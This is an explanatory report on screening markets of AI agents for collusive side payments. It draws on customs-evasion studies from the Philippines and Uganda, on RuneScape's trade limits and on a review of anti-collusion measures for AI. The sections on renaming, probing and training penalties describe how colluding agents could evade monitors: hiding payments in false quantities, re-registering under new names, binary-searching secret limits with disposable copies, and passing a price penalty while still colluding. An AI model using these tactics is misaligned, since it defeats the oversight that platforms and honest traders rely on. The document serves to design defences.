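The Philippine government required private inspectors to check goods from nine Asian countries and territories, including Japan and Hong Kong, before shipment. Shipments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt, so some importers split their orders into small batches or understated the value. The government then lowered the threshold without warning, to $2,500 in May 1990 and $500 in November. Goods from the rest of the world didn't need inspection, so Yang used them as a comparison group.

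Importers first shifted shipments below the new threshold. The share of imports from the inspected countries that arrived in shipments of $500 to $2,500 rose sharply after May and fell just as sharply after November. Importers also sent more goods to export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could bring in materials without duty or inspection. The table compares the six months before the first change with the period from November 1990.

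| Share of imports, by value | Inspected countries, before | Inspected countries, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments of $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Shipments under $500 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Export processing zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

In Yang's regressions, the share in small shipments fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the other countries, and the share going to the zones rose by 2.7 points. The combined change was not statistically significant, so total avoidance may have stayed the same. Some of the shift may have been legal, because a factory could move into a zone and stop paying duty on its materials. But the shift was larger for products with higher tariffs, which suggests that importers wanted to avoid the duty, not just the delay of an inspection.

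Yang explains the shift with a simple model. An importer with duty *S* at stake chooses the share *g* of its goods to smuggle. The net gain from a smuggling method is

*S* × *g* − *λ* × *g*² − *F*,

where *F* is the cost of setting the method up and *λ* determines how quickly the risk and trouble grow with the share smuggled. The best share is *S*/(2*λ*). If method 2 costs more to set up than method 1 but has a lower *λ*, switching to it pays when

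*S* > 2 × √(*λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × (*F*₂ − *F*₁) / (*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)).

The same reasoning can apply to side payments if *S* is the amount that two agents want to transfer. Suppose *λ* is $50 for both mispricing and another channel, but the other channel costs $20 to set up, so the pair uses mispricing. If a new screen doubles *λ* for mispricing to $100, switching is worthwhile when *S* is above about $89. A pair that wants to transfer $60 keeps using mispricing but transfers 30% of that amount instead of 60%, while a pair that wants to transfer $100 switches channels and still transfers all of it. A screen could therefore reduce small payments while large ones continue through a channel where it doesn't detect them.

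Displacement is not inevitable. *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters*, a POP Center guide for police, disputes the common objection that making one crime harder only moves crime around. Yang acknowledges that earlier studies typically found little or no displacement, but argues that it is more likely when enforcement targets just one of several methods. A price screen targets only one of the ways traders can make side payments.

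### Cargo scanners in Uganda

In Uganda, by contrast, a check on quantities seems to have pushed importers towards false prices. In 2018, the country began scanning trucks at Busia and Malaba, two crossings on its border with Kenya. A scanner can reveal a false quantity or description, but not a false price. *You Can't Tax What You Can't See* (Davies, McNabb and Palanský, 2024) compared these crossings with entry points without scanners, using private importers' customs declarations from July 2016 to June 2021.

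| Imports through crossings with scanners | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Value of untaxed goods | −89.4% |
| Quantity of taxed goods | +38.8% |
| Unit price of taxed goods | −49.2% |
| Value of taxed goods | −7.7% |
| Tax collected | −9.8% |

The estimates come from separate regressions, so multiplying the changes in quantity and price doesn't give the change in value. Together, the estimates suggest that importers stopped passing off taxed goods as untaxed ones and leaving items off the form, and cut their declared prices instead. An importer of 100 boxes worth $10 each might once have declared 60 boxes at $10. With a scanner at the border, it has to declare all 100, but it can keep the total at $600 by declaring a price of $6.

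That would leave the tax unchanged, but Uganda collected less. Davies and colleagues suggest that underpricing spread to trades that importers had declared honestly. An importer that had declared some boxes at $10 might have to declare $6 for those too, because two prices for the same box would look suspicious. The low prices would also pull down the price customs regarded as normal, making underpricing safer for other importers. The firms that imported most often paid 21.4% less tax after the scanners arrived, while moderately frequent importers paid 64.4% more.

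This explanation is plausible but not certain. Only two crossings had scanners, and a shift towards cheaper varieties of the same product would also lower the average unit price. Davies and colleagues found no significant change when they compared total tax receipts by crossing, without separating products. The declared prices may also differ from what importers paid. Agents on a platform that logs payments could not misreport what they paid, but they could still lower a benchmark taken from their own trades.

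A price filter would have been useful in Uganda because the evasion moved into prices. IGC's *How firms find new ways to evade taxes*, a summary from the research centre that funded the study, recommends checking declared values against international market prices in addition to scanning. A platform that checked only prices would give agents a reason to move side payments out of prices and into parts of the trade it didn't check, although neither customs study tested that case.

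### What prices cannot show

A false quantity leaves the unit price looking normal, as when an agent pays for 13 documents at $100 each and receives ten. To find the missing three, an investigator needs an independent count of what the seller delivered. *Containing Tariff Evasion* does something close to this with customs data, matching French export records with Madagascar's import records by container so that both describe the same shipment.

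A mismatch between two records does not prove cheating, however. *Strategic or Confused Firms?* (Almunia, Hjort and colleagues, 2024) found from Ugandan value-added tax returns that buyers and sellers reported different amounts 79% of the time, and that about a quarter of firms misreported in ways that increased their own tax. Two colluding agents would cheat without creating a mismatch, because both would record 13 documents. The platform would have to count the actual files.

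The price sometimes does reveal a false description. According to *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (2025), traders declare plastic waste as new plastic to avoid Malaysia's import controls and a combined tax of 34%, but they still declare the price of scrap, which is far too cheap for new plastic. A price filter would have missed these shipments if the traders had also declared the price of new plastic. It would likewise miss an agent that pays the full $100 for a careless translation worth $70. Only inspecting the work would reveal the hidden $30, and because the price gives no reason to inspect it, the platform would have to inspect some normally priced jobs at random.

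Favours may involve no price. B can stay out of the bidding for this week's contract in return for A staying out of next week's. A can also pay B $10,000 three months before it is due, which is worth about $300 to B at an interest rate of 12% a year. To find such exchanges, an investigator would need records of the contracts each agent could have bid for, the bids it withdrew, the customers and data it passed on, and the dates of its payments.

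A participant in the arrangement may be the best source of evidence. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, review how people fight collusion and propose equivalents for AI agents. One is a leniency programme, in which the first agent to report an arrangement and hand over its logs escapes punishment. They warn that agents could file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. They did not test their proposals.

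Some items have no comparable sales to use as a benchmark. If A buys a unique dataset from B for $5,000, the platform can still look at what B spent on collecting it, what others offered and what A did with it afterwards. If A never opened the dataset, the platform would have reason to ask why, though A may have had a good reason for buying it, such as keeping the data from a competitor.

### Renaming, probing and replaying agents

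A trader flagged by a screen can start again under another name, as human firms already do. Dietrich, Markhof and Vincent (2026) found in *The cost of bureaucratic fragmentation* that firms in Kampala, Uganda, avoided tax by re-registering under new identities, among other methods. To uncover this, they had to link city and national tax records for 155,000 firms.

An AI agent can take on a new identity with almost no effort. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who changes 1% of a sanctioned model's parameters and releases it as a new model. Nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as a different agent.

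Renaming also weakens tests that average a pair's trades. With price noise of 20%, a test of 100 trades has a 90% chance of detecting a markup of 8.7%. If the seller changes its name after every five trades, the platform sees 20 pairs with five trades each. The test then has less than a 2% chance of flagging each pair, and about a 30% chance of flagging at least one. A flagged pair gives the investigator only five of the 100 trades to examine. The platform should group trades by something harder to change than a name, such as the owner's verified identity or the bank account that receives the money.

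Agents can also find the limits of a screen by experiment. Suppose a platform immediately blocks any price above a secret limit somewhere between $100 and $200. Two accomplices can try $150, then $125 or $175, and keep halving the range. After seven attempts they will know the limit to the nearest dollar, and they can use disposable copies of themselves for attempts that might be blocked. Idowu and colleagues note that agents can change strategy within minutes or hours, while regulations take years to change. The platform could slow the search by delaying its response and varying the limit at random.

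Operators also have an advantage, because they can record almost everything an agent does. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging messages, bids, prices and payments, along with whatever an agent reads from or writes to its memory. An auditor can then replay an episode under different conditions, for instance with the agents' communication cut off or with a neutral seller, and see whether the suspicious pattern persists.

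A platform with access to the agents could test for displacement directly. Yang had to rely on countries that happened to be outside the inspection programme, but a platform could copy the agents, tell half the copies about the screen, and compare the two groups' prices, deliveries and withdrawn bids. If overpayments fell in the informed group while missing documents became more common, the payments would have moved. This is a proposal, and it works only if copies in a test behave like agents in the market.

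### Using the screen as a training penalty

A developer could use the screen during training by lowering an agent's score whenever its prices looked suspicious. An experiment by Chica, Guo and Lerman, described by Idowu and colleagues, offers some support for this. Simple pricing programs that learned by trial and error colluded on high prices. When the experimenters added a penalty for pricing above the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, almost to zero for the largest penalties.

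But those programs only had to set prices. A language-model agent also negotiates quantities, deadlines and other terms, so it has more ways to avoid a penalty on prices. Suppose training penalises an agent for every dollar by which a price lies outside a range of $80 to $120. If the agent prices a $100 job at $130 to hide a $30 side payment, it is penalised for $10. Splitting the $30 across two jobs at $115 each avoids the penalty. Billing for 13 documents at $100 each and delivering ten would move $300, also without a penalty. Training might instead make the agent honest, since honest pricing avoids the penalty too, but the training score would be the same either way.

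This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people or programs have a reason to optimise it. Suppose 100 pairs make side payments and the screen flags 80 of them. After training, it flags none. All 80 may have stopped, or 10 may have stopped while 70 switched to false quantities, and the developer can no longer use the screen to tell which happened.

Honest agents may also learn to avoid legitimate trades. If any unusual price lowers an agent's score, the agent may refuse urgent jobs that are worth $150 or offer no discount on bulk orders. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties can discourage legitimate cooperation in this way.

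It is safer to keep the screen out of training and use it to evaluate the finished agent. A developer that trains on it needs other checks that never affect the agent's score, such as delivery counts and random audits. Idowu and colleagues also recommend that the team that trains agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. Otherwise that team could improve its results by changing the agent or by loosening the test.

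### RuneScape's ban on unbalanced trades

A platform can forbid suspicious prices instead of looking for them. Jagex tried this in its online game RuneScape, where some players were buying the game's gold coins with real money. The seller then had to deliver the coins inside the game, which they could do through an uneven trade.

Around the start of 2008, Jagex banned such trades. The rules in Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal* still allowed players to use the game's central exchange at prices within 5% of the market price. Paying members could also make slightly unequal trades, within a limit that depended on their progress in the game.

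If Jagex had limited only trades, a seller could still have delivered the gold by losing a fight on purpose. Engadget's *RuneScape's wilderness PvP and free trade have returned* (2011) explains that Jagex also restricted the stakes in duels and stopped players from fighting in the Wilderness, an area where the winner could loot the loser.

In *Does trading suck?*, Koster (2007) responds to another blogger's proposal to stop players from giving each other gold and to make auctions anonymous, so that nobody could pay an accomplice 1,000 gold for a worthless rock. Koster argues that such a ban would also have to cover every other form of trade and help, including healing another player.

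The rules affected honest players as well as gold sellers. When Jagex held a vote on restoring free trade and Wilderness fights, more than 91% of over 1.2 million votes were in favour, according to Jagex's *Wilderness and Free Trade to return on February 1st* (2011). Both returned in February 2011. In a forum thread from the day they returned, *The Wilderness and Free Trade Return!* (2011), one player was delighted that a friend had just given them 5 million coins. Another had offered herbs and seeds at 5% below the normal price and found no buyers. The vote combined two questions, so it doesn't show how many players objected to the trade limit alone. It also doesn't show how much gold selling the limit prevented.

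RuneScape Wiki's *Wilderness and Free Trade Vote* reports that Jagex considered lifting the limits because it had become better at combating bots and account theft. Jagex later introduced a narrower rule, described in its *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*, that applied only to new free accounts, which could give away no more than 25,000 coins' worth of value in 24 hours. A similar cap on new agents would make disposable names less useful without affecting established traders. But someone with 100 new accounts could still give away 2.5 million coins a day, so a cap works best if new identities are also hard to obtain.

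### Price limits, audits, quotes and anonymity

The table compares a price screen with four alternatives for a market of AI agents.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it leaves open | Honest trade it blocks or burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price screen | Large or repeated mispricing | False quantities, favours, items without a benchmark | Little, unless the platform holds flagged trades |
| Hard price limit | All prices outside the limit | Smaller mispricing and every other channel | Urgent jobs, unusually good work, large discounts, gifts |
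| Random audits | Any payment that leaves evidence | Most payments on any one day | None directly, but traders must supply records |
| Competitive quotes | Overpaying a partner for work others would do for less | Rigged bids, favours outside the contract | Urgent or confidential jobs, long-term partnerships |
| Anonymous matching | Choosing whom to overpay | Secret signals between partners | Repeat business, work that depends on knowing the customer |

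A hard limit works better for identical items than for bespoke jobs. If honest prices have noise of 20%, a limit of 5% either side of the benchmark would stop about 80% of honest trades from going through at the agreed price. As with the price screen, a much wider limit would allow most of those trades but also larger side payments.

Random audits can cover channels that a price screen misses, because an auditor can examine the work, the messages and the surrounding deals. They also make it harder for agents to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. If audits are rare, the penalty must be large to deter collusion. In the opening contract example, A and B together gained $50 by colluding. If the platform audits 2% of trades and an audit finds 80% of side payments, the chance of being caught is 1.6%, so the penalty would have to exceed $3,125. An agent that can disappear and return under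 a new name won't pay it, so the platform would need a deposit or a claim on the owner.

Audits that delay goods or payments burden honest traders too. Ali, Kneller and Milner estimate that exports dropped by 8% to 11% after Pakistan began scanning US-bound containers before shipment (*Implementation in Pakistan of the US Integrated Cargo Containers Control program*). A platform can avoid most of this burden by auditing completed trades from its logs.

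Competitive quotes can be binding as well as serve as a benchmark. If an agent must accept the best suitable offer, it cannot pay its partner $130 when someone else would do the job for $100. Secret bids suit this rule better than an open auction. Idowu and colleagues explain that open bidding lets colluding bidders signal to one another and immediately punish anyone who breaks the agreement, whereas secret bids let a member undercut the others before they can respond. The rule is wasteful for small jobs, since collecting five offers for a five-cent purchase could easily cost more than any side payment it prevented.

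Anonymous matching makes it expensive to aim a payment at one partner. Suppose the platform assigns each job at random to one of 20 equally suitable sellers, and A does not know which one it has. If A overpays by $30 every time, its accomplice receives $30 on average for every $600 that A gives away. The protection disappears if the accomplice can identify itself, perhaps by quoting $130.07 or replying after exactly nine seconds. Random assignment also prevents a buyer from returning to a seller that does better work because it has learned the buyer's vocabulary. Idowu and colleagues suggest pseudonyms that change over time, but the platform must still know which agent is behind each one, or it will lose the trading history it needs to test a pair of agents for side payments.
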